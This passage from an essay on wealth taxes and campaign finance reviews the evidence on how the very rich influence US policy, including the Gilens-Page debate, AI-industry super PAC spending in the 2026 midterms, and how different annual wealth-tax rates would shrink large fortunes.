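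It is doubtful that regulating the political uses of money is more intrusive than taxing wealth. A contribution limit requires records only of payments to campaigns, whereas a wealth tax requires someone to value a person's houses, paintings and private companies every year. But a system that tried to catch every political use of money would have to examine grants to think tanks, gifts to friends and perhaps dinner parties. A wealth tax with a high threshold would also have the advantage of applying to very few people.

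Schemmel's argument about effectiveness is stronger. Dorf cites the law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan, who compared political money to water that finds another way in when someone seals the doors and windows. Seattle's vouchers offer only limited reassurance, because they mainly add money from other sources. Maine's cap would have been a better test. Owners can also avoid taxes by moving or hiding assets, but once the government has collected a dollar, its former owner can't spend it on another kind of influence.

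The analogy is weaker for structural power. If other investors buy the shares, a tax may leave that power as intact as contribution limits do. Partial disarmament may also achieve little, because a country that scraps half its nuclear weapons can still destroy its enemies' cities. Similarly, Musk could lose half his fortune and keep up his donations.

Rules and taxes are closest to being substitutes in campaign finance. If the law limited every donor to $5,000, a billionaire could give no more than a successful dentist, and shrinking his fortune would do almost nothing more to limit his donations. Britain and Canada limit campaign spending, so they have less reason to use taxes for that purpose. In the United States, a wealth tax would have to replace rules that the courts forbid, and it would have to be very steep. Even a tax on political spending might not deter the largest donors. If every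 $1 of campaign spending cost a donor $10 after tax, Musk's $250 million would have cost him $2.5 billion, or less than 0.3% of his fortune on 1 December.

Taxing wealth and regulating its use each cover something the other misses. A steep tax could prevent purchases on the scale of Twitter, which campaign finance law doesn't address. Safety regulation can govern an AI company whose founders would keep control after paying the tax (rules on voting shares raise separate problems). Contribution limits would also restrain people with moderate fortunes who pool their money.

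A wealth tax could also pay for vouchers. Seattle's candidates received about $7 for every voucher packet the city sent. At the same rate of use, a national program covering the roughly 240 million Americans eligible to vote would give candidates about $1.7 billion per election. That is two-thirds of what the hundred biggest donor families spent in 2024. The program, including administration, would cost less than half of 1% of the annual revenue that supporters expect from the Five and Dime tax.

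Starting with the rules on political money could also make a wealth tax easier to pass. According to Jacobin's *Billionaires Always Want to Maintain Control* (2026), billionaires spent massively against Proposition 40, which California's voters defeated. Legislators who funded their campaigns with vouchers would have less to fear from the people they proposed to tax.

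## How much policy influence the very wealthy have

Supporters of campaign finance rules and of wealth taxes both assume that money gives the rich more say over what governments do. Political scientists have compared policy with what people at different income levels want, asked rich people how they take part in politics, run experiments on congressional offices, and followed donations through elections. The evidence mostly supports the assumption, but much of it concerns people far less rich than the founders of AI companies.

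### Whose preferences policy follows

The most famous study is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they called affluent. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the change happened within four years.

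When Gilens and Page looked at middle-income Americans alone, the group's support predicted which policy changes were adopted. It no longer did when they put middle-income Americans, affluent Americans and interest groups into one model. The coefficient, which measures how strongly a group's support is associated with adoption when the other groups' positions are held fixed, was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.03 for the middle-income group. A change that a fifth of the affluent favored had about an 18% chance of adoption, compared with 45% for one that four-fifths of them favored. Middle-income support made almost no difference to a change's chances. Journalists concluded that the United States was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not called it one.

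It is hard to tell how much influence the rich have because they and the middle class usually want the same policies. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win*, found that the two groups agreed more than 90% of the time, and that the rich won 53% of their disagreements. Bashir (2015) likewise found 185 questions on which the groups took opposite sides, and the middle class got its way on 47% of them.

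These nearly equal win rates understate the advantage of the affluent. Only a third of the proposed changes happened, so whoever opposes a change usually wins, and Bashir notes that when the groups disagreed, the middle opposed change more often. Suppose the middle was the opponent in 60% of those cases and neither group had any influence. The middle would then have won about 53% of the time and the affluent 47%, the reverse of what happened. But with only 185 cases, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

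People can also get the policies they want without having influence. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence," in which ordinary people get what they want only when richer people want it too. The political scientist Peter Enns replied in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Enns reports in *Reconsidering the Middle* that Gilens answered that the overlap between the two groups' preferences was too small to conclude that the middle class was likely to be satisfied. The size of the overlap doesn't matter to someone who cares about non-domination, because people who get what they want only when the rich happen to agree have no power of their own.

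### The argument over the statistics

If two groups nearly always agree, it is hard to tell which one politicians are listening to. Bashir ran simulations in which middle-income people had more than half as much influence as the affluent, and reported that the Gilens and Page method would wrongly put middle-income influence near zero in over 20% of trials. This part of his critique is weak, because his program shrank middle-income influence when it converted outcomes to yes or no, then shrank it further by discarding about 95% of the simulated datasets. Without those two steps, fewer than 1% of trials give a result near zero.

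Enns (2026) made a more serious criticism a decade later in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. The raw correlation between the preferences of the middle and the affluent is 0.94. Gilens and Page attributed part of that to survey error and corrected for it, which lowered the correlation to 0.78 and made the groups easier to separate. Enns shows that the results depend heavily on the size of this correction, and he thinks the correction is almost certainly too large.

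He also objects to a method that Gilens had used in earlier work and many others copied. It keeps only the questions on which support differs by more than 10 percentage points between income groups. This can hide the influence of the poor, as four invented policies show.

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (the rich like it more) | 20% | 40% | 35% |
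| B (the rich like it more) | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C (the poor like it more) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D (the poor like it more) | 80% | 60% | 35% |

Between A and B, and again between C and D, support among the poor rises by 30 points and the chance of adoption rises by 15 points. But if we pool all four, the chance of adoption averages 35% at 20%, 50% and 80% support, so the views of the poor seem not to matter. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group disappears when the groups are combined.

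Enns tested whether this could explain the published findings by simulating policies on which the poor and the affluent had exactly equal influence. On the simulated data, the standard method gave coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 in the real data. When he accounted for the higher passage rate of policies the affluent like more, the real coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

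That allowance is the weak point in his argument, because if policies that the rich prefer are more likely to pass, that could itself be a sign of their power. In the invented table, the chance of adoption never falls as support among the rich rises, so a legislature that listened only to the rich could produce a very similar table. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) put this doubt to Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, and Enns answered that the pattern is hard to read as an advantage. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor favored a $700 million cut to Medicare. Most of the affluent opposed the cut, so a better chance of passing it would hardly have served them.

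Enns accepts that his own method can't settle the matter, because in further simulations where only one group had any influence, it wrongly found that both did. He concludes that the data can't show which income group politicians follow, though they do show that policy responds to the public as a whole at least as strongly as to business groups. There is therefore no good evidence that ordinary Americans have no influence, or that they have as much as the affluent.

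Studies of Germany by Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer, of the Netherlands by Schakel, and of Norway by Mathisen found that policy there also tilts toward the better-off. Enns points out that Schakel and Mathisen followed the method he criticizes. Elkjær and Iversen, comparing redistribution across rich democracies, found policy closer to what the middle class wanted. If the Dutch and Norwegian results are right, donations may not fully explain the tilt, because private money plays a much smaller part in those countries' elections. Politicians there may favor the better-off because they come from the same social circles, which a limit on donations wouldn't change.

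### Why the top tenth cannot stand in for billionaires

The affluent in these studies are not very rich. Gilens and Page put an affluent household's income at about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Enns's example of an affluent family is one with two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. He notes that some political networks of the superrich expect members to donate more each year than such a family earns.

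Gilens and Page knew this, but argued that the affluent were still a usable proxy. On 13 policy questions in a 2011 survey, the views of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10%, but only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. They inferred that billionaires probably want what the affluent want, only more so, and that the very rich must have more influence than they estimated. But the top 2% make up a fifth of the top 10%, so the two groups' views correlate partly because the groups overlap. The top 2% also includes millions of people, few of whom could afford to fund a super PAC.

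Affluent Americans and billionaires should also be treated separately because they tend to support different parties. Zacher's *Polarization of the Rich* shows that affluent Americans used to vote Republican and now vote for Democrats, while most billionaires' political money goes to Republicans. The survey questions also end in 2002, eight years before *Citizens United*, so better statistical methods could not show what super PACs have done since.

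### What very rich people want and do

For *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013), Page, Bartels and Seawright surveyed 83 rich residents of the Chicago area whose average wealth was about $14 million. Only 35% wanted the federal government to spend whatever was necessary on good public schools, compared with 87% of the general public. Only 40% supported a minimum wage high enough to keep a full-time worker's family out of poverty, compared with 78% of the public. About half of the rich respondents had recently contacted a congressional office, and many of those described a fairly narrow economic interest of their own.

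The survey is good evidence that rich people have different priorities and unusual access. It can't show that they got what they wanted, and it covered only 83 people in one city. The respondents were also closer in wealth to an ordinary household than to Musk, whose fortune on 1 December was over 60,000 times their average.

Billionaires rarely answer surveys, so for *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018), Page, Seawright and Lacombe searched ten years of public statements by the 100 richest Americans. They found that 97% had said nothing about Social Security policy, even though many gave money to politicians who wanted to cut benefits. They call this stealth politics, meaning that billionaires pursue unpopular aims quietly so that voters can't hold anyone to account. But some billionaires may have no opinion about Social Security and give to Republicans for other reasons. Musk's constant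 posting also suggests that the pattern has weakened among the owners of AI fortunes.

Some billionaires take office themselves instead of donating to politicians. *Billionaire Politicians*, by Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, found that more than 11% of the world's billionaires had held or sought political office. That rate is far higher than among ordinary citizens, and it measures political power directly, without requiring an estimate of how much influence a donation bought. The billionaires who entered politics tended to aim for powerful positions, win their elections and lean to the right, and the practice was more common in autocracies than in democracies. These findings do not show that wealth alone put them in office, because the ambition that makes someone a billionaire may also make them a successful politician.

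### What donations buy

The best evidence that donating gets people access to politicians comes from an experiment. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All the members had donated to campaigns, but the researchers chose at random which offices would be told this and which would be told only that the members were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when told they would be meeting donors. Because the assignment was random, the difference can't be due to donors being better informed or having more in common with the politician. These were ordinary donors, and someone who has given $10 million presumably has less trouble getting a meeting.

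Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025), in *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United*, compared how members of Congress voted on particular bills with their constituents' views on the same bills in a large national survey. After 2010, members voted in line with people in the top three income brackets 2.1 percentage points more often than before, and in line with people in the bottom three 4.2 points less often, which widened the gap by 6.3 points. It grew in both parties, and most on taxes and spending.

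Over the same period, the top 0.1% of donors, roughly a thousand people in each election cycle, increased their share of all contributions from 2.3% to 15.5%. More than 12% of them were billionaires or close relatives of billionaires. The shift in voting was larger among members who relied more on big donors, but those donors might have picked politicians who already agreed with them. To account for this, Babenko and colleagues looked at what happened when large donors died, because a death cuts off money suddenly and for reasons unrelated to how a politician votes. They still found a link between big donations and votes.

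This is the strongest evidence that large donors change policy, and it covers the years that Gilens and Page could not. Its main limitation is that "the wealthy" are again survey respondents, and the highest income bracket starts at $150,000, so the preferences of comfortable households stand in for those of very rich donors. If billionaires want something that families on $150,000 don't, such as lighter regulation of AI, this method would miss it.

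Lobbying seems to have less effect than many people assume. Gilens and Page describe a study by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues of 98 issues before Congress, which found that the side with more resources was only modestly more likely to win. Money often goes to both sides of a large dispute, and defending the status quo costs less than changing it.

Money has even less effect on how people vote in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, and its best estimate was that campaign contact had zero effect on which candidate people chose. By November, most voters know which party they prefer. Campaigns had more effect in primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose, and in votes on ballot measures. Most of the experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits rather than the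 television advertising that super PACs mainly buy, so a large advertising campaign might have somewhat more effect.

### The 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI companies and their owners spent heavily, but billionaires as a whole spent far more. In *Billionaires Buying Elections*, Welch (2026) counted over $1.7 billion from 170 billionaire families by 28 August, including $962 million from just 15 of them. Welch works for an advocacy group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, and her total includes money from companies the families control, but it is based on public records. About 69% of the money supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the Democrats then won control of Congress.

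Corporations, which had mostly stayed out of super PACs in the years after *Citizens United*, also spent more. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* put their total at $517 million by the end of June, 12% more than in the whole 2024 cycle.

AI money came through two rival networks of super PACs. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave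 it $1 million. That is about 0.004% of what his shares were worth on 30 November. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of it went to elections.

Leading the Future and Public First had their largest fight over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

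Leading the Future's target lost despite having almost twice as much AI money behind him, but the seat went to Lasher, who also wanted AI safety rules. We can't tell whether the attacks worked, because Lasher might have won anyway.

The networks became more cautious as voters turned against data centers. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

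The cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI networks copied, did no better. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that it spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate from Ohio, and he won. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White separated the races by how close they were expected to be:

| Fairshake's races | Won | Total | Success rate |
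| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |

Choosing at random would, on average, have picked the winner in nine of the 18 competitive races. The industry did better in primaries, as one would expect from Kalla and Broockman's experiments. Of the $48.5 million it spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners.

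### What win rates leave out

A donor's win rate depends on which races the donor enters, so these defeats don't show that money matters little in politics. A donor who backs safe candidates will win more often than one who takes on popular opponents. Fairshake may have moved the Ohio vote by several points and still lost, or it may have had no effect. Finding out would require knowing how Brown would have done without the $64 million spent against him.

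Donors can also gain from races whose result was never in doubt. A candidate who was certain to win still knows who paid for the advertisements, and the access experiment suggests that donors find it easier to get a meeting. White describes the small sums that Fairshake spread across safe seats as rewards for loyalty to the industry. On this view, those 74 victories are a poor measure of Fairshake's ability to win elections, but the spending may have been a sensible investment in the next Congress.

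The threat of spending can matter more than the spending. When Brown lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake immediately claimed credit, and White argues that much of its leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of being targeted next. A politician who fears an $8 million campaign may never propose a bill like the RAISE Act, and someone considering a run for office may decide against it. Campaign Legal Center asserts that super PACs affect who is able to run. Such effects are plausible but very hard to measure, because there is no record of bills that were never proposed or candidates who never ran. Politicians also become less afraid when the threats fail, so the defeats of 2026 may have reduced both industries' influence more than the lost seats alone would have.

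Rich donors on opposite sides can partly offset each other's influence, as the two AI networks did in New York. Defenders of large fortunes could fairly cite this as the pluralism they value, but it doesn't give people without money an equal say. When AI investors fund one side of an argument about AI and an AI company's leaders fund the other, the two groups have a lot of control over what the argument is about.

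### Media, investment and control of companies

Evidence on shaping opinion is decent for television and poor for most other things. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared towns where cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with similar towns where they had not, and estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, found that after Sinclair bought a group of local stations in 2017, their coverage moved to the right and toward national politics, compared with other stations in the same areas. Owners can therefore change what people see, and half a point can decide a close election. The effects of paying for think tanks, foundations and university research are much harder to isolate. Studies of television also do not show how much an owner could achieve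 by adjusting the political answers of an AI model that people consult in private.

Structural power is the hardest channel to study, because it leaves no donations or meetings to count. The best evidence comes from comparing cases. *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) examines why American officials could press even healthy banks into accepting government capital in 2008, while in Britain HSBC refused it. HSBC earned most of its money abroad, so British officials had little to threaten it with, whereas the American banks depended on their home market. By the same logic, an AI company that can build its data centers in several countries has more power over any one government. But HSBC held this power as a company, regardless of who owned its shares.

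Anyone can see who controls a listed company without a statistical model, because voting rights are public. It is still uncertain how much the decisions of an AI company's controlling owners affect everyone else, because that depends on how powerful the technology becomes and how strictly governments regulate it.

The evidence is therefore strongest for political spending, especially its effect on access and on how legislators vote, and weakest for structural power. This is a problem for the case for a wealth tax, because political spending is also the form of influence that costs the rich least. Welch's 170 families are together worth more than $4 trillion, so the $1.7 billion they spent was about 0.04% of their wealth.

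## What tax rates would shrink the largest fortunes

A wealth tax can raise a lot of money and still let every large fortune keep growing. According to *Progressive Wealth Taxation* (Saez and Zucman, 2019), an annual rate of 1% raises revenue forever but barely reduces the concentration of wealth. Rates of 2% or 3% reduce it eventually, and rates well above 3% reduce it quickly, but then the revenue doesn't last. A legislature therefore has to decide whether it wants the most revenue, slower growth of the largest fortunes, or fortunes too small to give their owners outsized influence.

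### How a fortune grows under a tax

Suppose someone starts with a fortune of W0, earns a return of r each year, and then pays a fraction τ of everything he owns. After t years he has:

W0 × [(1 + r)(1 − τ)]^t

A fortune that grows at rate r and is taxed at rate τ each year stays the same size if (1 + r)(1 − τ) = 1, so the break-even tax rate is r/(1 + r). That is 10.7% for a fortune growing at 12% a year and 23% for one growing at 30%. The table shows how large a $200 billion fortune would be after ten years.

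| Annual tax | 7% growth | 12% growth | 30% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $393 billion | $621 billion | $2,757 billion |
| 2% | $321 billion | $508 billion | $2,253 billion |
| 5% | $236 billion | $372 billion | $1,651 billion |
| 10% | $137 billion | $217 billion | $961 billion |
| Break-even rate | 6.5% | 10.7% | 23.1% |

Whatever the return, ten years of a 5% tax leaves the owner with 60% of what he would otherwise have had, and ten years of a 10% tax leaves him with 35%. Whether the fortune shrinks over those ten years depends on how fast it would have grown without the tax.

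These figures assume that the owner spends nothing, gives nothing away, avoids no tax and pays on the whole fortune. The last assumption matters little at this scale, since the Five and Dime tax would average 9.99% on $200 billion, despite its exemption and lower bracket. Spending and gifts would make the fortune smaller than the table shows, and avoidance would make it larger.

Growth of 12% a year is plausible for the very richest. Saez and Zucman list Bezos at $160 billion in 2018, so his $377 billion on 1 December 2026 implies growth of about 11% a year. A 5% annual tax over those eight years would have left him with roughly $250 billion, still far more than he started with. Zuckerberg's fortune grew by at least 16% a year over the same period. But these are two of the biggest winners, and nobody could have confidently predicted which fortunes would grow this fast. Growth of 30% a year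 is possible for a few years in a young AI company, but not for decades.

A single rate therefore does least to shrink the fortunes that grow fastest. Wojciech Kopczuk, an economist who commented on Saez and Zucman's paper, shows that a wealth tax of τ takes the same amount as a tax of τ(1 + r)/r on the year's return, where r is the rate of return. A 5% wealth tax takes 172% of the gain from a fortune growing at 3%, but only 22% of the gain from one growing at 30%. An heir's cautiously invested fortune would shrink while an AI founder's kept growing fast. Kopczuk thinks this is a reason to tax income from capital instead, though an income tax below 100% cannot shrink a growing fortune.

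### What the current bills would do

Two federal bills from March 2026 would tax wealth every year. Senator Warren's would take 2% of household wealth above $50 million and 3% above $1 billion, according to a letter to her from Saez and Zucman (2026). The top rate would rise to 6% if Congress also enacted Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance. Senator Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna's bill would tax billionaires' wealth at 5%. EconoFact judged that neither bill had enough support in Congress.

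In their letter on the Sanders bill, Saez and Zucman (2026) report that the average wealth of roughly the 400 richest Americans grew by 6.5% a year after inflation from 1982 to 2025. Average family income grew about five percentage points more slowly. At the same growth rate, the bills would have the following effects:

- Warren's 3% rate would leave the top fortunes growing at 3.3% a year after inflation, still well ahead of family incomes.
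- Sanders's 5% rate would leave them growing at 1.2%, close to the growth of family incomes, so the gap would stop widening.
- Warren's 6% rate would hold them almost constant.

The average overstates how fast a typical large fortune grows, because newly rich people replace those who drop off the list. It probably understates growth at the very top. In *Wealth Taxation*, Saez and Zucman (2022) found that the share of national wealth held by the richest 0.0001%, 18 people in 2021, had risen tenfold since 1982.

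The summary of the Sanders bill justifies the tax partly by the danger to democracy. Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a remark attributed to the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, that a country can have democracy or great wealth in a few hands but not both. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders and Khanna Introduce Legislation to Tax Billionaire Wealth* puts the fortunes of America's 938 billionaires at $8.2 trillion and expects $4.4 trillion in revenue over a decade. Ten years of a 5% tax on $8.2 trillion would raise only $4.1 trillion, even if nobody avoided it and it applied to the first billion too. Raising $4.4 trillion would therefore require billionaires as a group to become richer, at least in dollar terms, while paying the tax. On these figures, the bill would slow the concentration of wealth much more than reverse it.

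The Five and Dime tax, a campaign proposal rather than one of these bills, would go further. If the largest fortunes grew by 6.5% a year after inflation, its 10% rate would halve them in about 16 years. According to an op-ed in The Hill about a Tax Policy Center analysis, the tax would cut billionaires' share of national wealth from 4% to 3%.

### The rate that raises the most money

A higher rate collects more from each dollar of wealth but leaves fewer dollars to tax in later years. Saez and Zucman work out where these effects balance. If every billionaire has paid the tax for T years, their wealth is (1 − τ)^T of what it would have been, so revenue is proportional to:

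τ × (1 − τ)^T

Revenue is highest when the tax rate τ equals 1/(1 + T). American billionaires in 2018 had been on the *Forbes* list for 15 years on average, so T is 15 and the revenue-maximizing rate is 1/16, or 6.25%. That rate would be 100% in the first year of an unexpected tax, because owners could not have responded yet. If the same families stayed on top forever, the long-run rate would fall toward zero, because even a low tax would eventually use up its base.

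The formula for the revenue-maximizing tax rate doesn't include the growth rate of fortunes, so the tax that raises the most money may not shrink them. Under a 6.25% annual tax, a $200 billion fortune growing at 12% a year would still reach $326 billion in ten years. To shrink the fortune, a government would have to tax it at more than 10.7% a year, and in the long run it would collect less from billionaires as a whole than it would at 6.25%.

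The revenue-maximizing rate depends on how long billionaires have paid the tax, and AI fortunes are new. If the average billionaire had paid for only five years, the rate would be almost 17%. Saez and Zucman also assume perfect enforcement and ignore the income tax and other taxes the government would lose as fortunes shrank. Counting those losses would lower the rate. The rate would also be lower if billionaires responded to the tax by spending or giving away much more.

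### What wealth taxes would have done since 1982

Saez and Zucman used the *Forbes* lists of the 400 richest Americans from 1982 to 2018 to calculate how much smaller each fortune would have been if its owner had paid a wealth tax in every year it was due. They simulated Warren's 2019 plan (a top rate of 3%), Sanders's 2019 plan (rates rising to 8% above $10 billion), and a "radical" tax of 10% above $1 billion.

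| In 2018 | Actual | Warren plan | Sanders plan | Radical tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 400's share of US wealth | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Jeff Bezos | $160.0 billion | $86.8 billion | $43.0 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Bill Gates | $97.0 billion | $36.4 billion | $9.9 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Mark Zuckerberg | $61.0 billion | $44.2 billion | $28.6 billion | $21.3 billion |
| Jim Walton, a Walmart heir | $45.2 billion | $15.1 billion | $5.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
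| Tax from the top 400 | None | $49 billion | $62 billion | $66 billion |

The radical tax would have removed about 96% of Gates's fortune but only 65% of Zuckerberg's, because Zuckerberg became a billionaire much later. AI founders also became billionaires recently, so even a very steep tax would take decades to shrink their fortunes by the same proportion as Gates's.

The simulation also shows that the choice between the Sanders plan and the radical tax matters much more for limiting the power of the rich than for raising revenue. Replacing the Sanders plan with the radical tax would have raised only $4 billion more in 2018, but it would have cut the combined wealth of the 15 richest people from $196 billion to $111 billion.

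The simulation probably overstates how much the taxes would shrink the largest fortunes, because it assumes that nobody evaded them and that owners kept investing and saving in the same proportions (the effects on investment are disputed). Even with these assumptions, 36 years of a 10% tax would only have returned the top 400 to about their 1982 share of 0.9%. By 2025 they held 4.1%, according to Cal State Fullerton.

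### Taxing wealth like pollution

Economists call a tax meant to discourage something harmful a corrective or Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. The usual example is a carbon tax, which would succeed as climate policy if emissions fell so far that it raised almost nothing. Moore (2023), in *Optimal Taxation with Political Externalities*, notes that Saez and Zucman make a similar argument about wealth, treating the unequal political power it creates as a harm to everyone else.

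A small change to their formula shows what follows. Suppose each dollar of billionaire wealth does h dollars of political harm a year, and the government gives no weight to billionaires' own losses. The best long-run rate is then:

τ = (1 + T × h)/(1 + T)

With T at 15 years, the rate is 6.25% if there is no harm, 10.9% if the harm is five cents per dollar, and 15.6% if it is ten cents. Compared with the revenue-maximizing rate of 6.25%, a 10.9% tax would raise about a fifth less money and leave billionaires with less than half as much wealth. Giving up that revenue to reduce their power is worthwhile if the harm is as large as supposed.

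However, nobody has measured h. The Cato Institute objects that one advocate of such a tax never says what harm great wealth does to others, and doubts that donations by the very rich change much. The evidence on donations and congressional votes is strong enough to rule out zero harm, but not to tell whether it is five cents or ten. Other work also points toward high rates at the top. Støstad and Cowell's *Inequality as an externality* (2024) finds that the current US tax system cannot reflect both the usual concern for people with less and a serious concern about inequality's wider harms. Nosrati's *The Political Economy of Optimal Taxation* judges taxes by their effect on unequal life chances and arrives at an annual rate of more than 10% on the richest.

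Kopczuk objects that a corrective tax should fall on the harm itself. Wealth is only a proxy for political power, and he would deal with that power by reforming the political system, much as he would deal with monopoly through competition law. A carbon tax is well aimed because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whereas one billionaire may use a fortune to influence elections while another stays out of politics. Saez and Zucman answer that competition law and limits on lobbying and campaign money have historically come and gone along with progressive taxes. Kopczuk's principle is sound when a better-aimed rule is available, but American courts have forbidden several of the rules he would need. The principle also has less force for someone who cares about non-domination, because on that view even political power that a billionaire never uses is part of the problem.

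### Does influence fall in proportion to wealth?

The formula also assumes that halving a billionaire's wealth halves the harm he does, which is clearly wrong for campaign spending. The American Prospect's *Billionaire Wealth Has Doubled So Far This Decade* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley's elite raised a $500 million fund to influence politics in California. One person with $200 billion could pay for it all with 0.25% of his fortune. After ten years of a 10% tax, with growth at 7%, it would still cost him less than 0.4% of what remained.

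When Saez and Zucman presented their paper, the economist Jason Furman said a wealth tax might lower the price of a table at a candidate's fundraising dinner, but the same seven richest Democrats in New York would be sitting at it. In his experience, candidates spend most of their time with donors worth tens or hundreds of millions, who wouldn't owe a tax on billionaires.

A wealth tax could increase political spending in the first few elections after it began. Under a 10% tax, a dollar kept for ten years at 7% growth becomes 69 cents instead of $1.97, so the owner gives up much less by spending it now. Furman and Kopczuk both expect some of this extra spending to go to politics. The effect should fade as fortunes shrink.

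Moore adds a subtler reason why influence may not rise with money. In his model, politicians listen most to donors whose *next* contribution depends on policy. A billionaire who would give one party $100 million whatever it did gives its candidates no reason to change their positions, while a less rich donor who might switch sides does. A tax could therefore reduce total donations without changing whom politicians listen to. Moore's own proposals concern taxes on donations. In his simulations, the best policy subsidizes small contributions generously and caps large ones, much as Canada does with its 75% tax credit on the first $400.

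Other kinds of influence depend more directly on the size of the fortune. Krugman suggests in *Talking Again With Gabriel Zucman* that the wealth of the very rich relative to national income shows how many "minions" they can buy. Someone with half as much money can employ lobbyists and scholars, fund foundations and buy companies on roughly half the scale. If a fortune falls far enough, its owner can also no longer afford a purchase the size of Twitter.

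Suppose donors are unwilling to spend more than 1% of their wealth on a single election. That percentage is a guess, and a generous one, since Musk's donations in 2024 were about 0.03% of his present fortune. A $250 million campaign would then require a fortune of $25 billion, so Musk's wealth would have to fall by 97% before he became unwilling to fund one. If his wealth otherwise grew at 12% a year, shrinking it that much in ten years would take an annual tax of about 38%, far above the rate in any bill before Congress.

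### Piketty's 90%

Thomas Piketty does propose rates on that scale. In *Capital and Ideology* (2019), he wanted ownership of very large fortunes to be only "temporary," as quoted in Fortune (2019). His annual tax would start at 0.1% for people with less than the average wealth, about €200,000 in France. The top rate would be 90%, on assets over $1 billion according to Globeistan's *One man’s radical plan to solve wealth inequality*. In *Billionaire Taxation and Wealth Redistribution* (2025), Piketty compares his plan with the more familiar proposal for a 2% tax on billionaires and describes his own as a progressive property tax on everything a person owns, without exemptions.

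At that rate, growth hardly matters. A $200 billion fortune growing at 12% would fall to $23 billion after one payment, $3.5 billion after two and $1.3 billion after three, even without counting the tax on the first billion. In practice, the tax would cap fortunes at about $1 billion, still a hundred times Robeyns's political limit, and would raise very little from the largest fortunes after the third year.

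Piketty earlier proposed much lower rates. According to a Tax Foundation analysis, that plan would have taxed wealth between $1.3 million and $6.5 million at 1% and wealth above that at 2%. An AI fortune could have kept growing almost as before at those rates, so the two plans differ in kind as well as in severity. Most of the disagreement about whether wealth taxes "work" is between people who have something like the 2% plan in mind and people who want something closer to the 90% one.

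### One-time, annual and inheritance taxes

If AI companies are making important decisions now, how soon a tax takes effect matters as much as its rate. The table shows the fortune of a founder who starts with $20 billion, about what each Anthropic founder held at the offer price. The fortune grows at 7% a year, and the founder dies after 40 years.

| Tax | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 40 years |
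| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $21.4 billion | $39.3 billion | $299 billion |
| One-time levy of 5% | $20.3 billion | $37.4 billion | $285 billion |
| One-time levy of 50% | $10.7 billion | $19.7 billion | $150 billion |
| 5% every year | $20.3 billion | $23.6 billion | $38.5 billion |
| 10% every year | $19.3 billion | $13.7 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 40% at death | $21.4 billion | $39.3 billion | $180 billion |

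A large one-time levy is the fastest way to shrink a fortune. California's 5% levy was far too small to do this, and EconoFact notes that owners could have spread the payments over five years. Kopczuk accepts that a sudden levy does little to discourage saving if people believe the government won't repeat it, but he thinks a promise not to repeat it is hard to keep. Some European countries used the Second World War to justify one-time levies on fortunes made during it.

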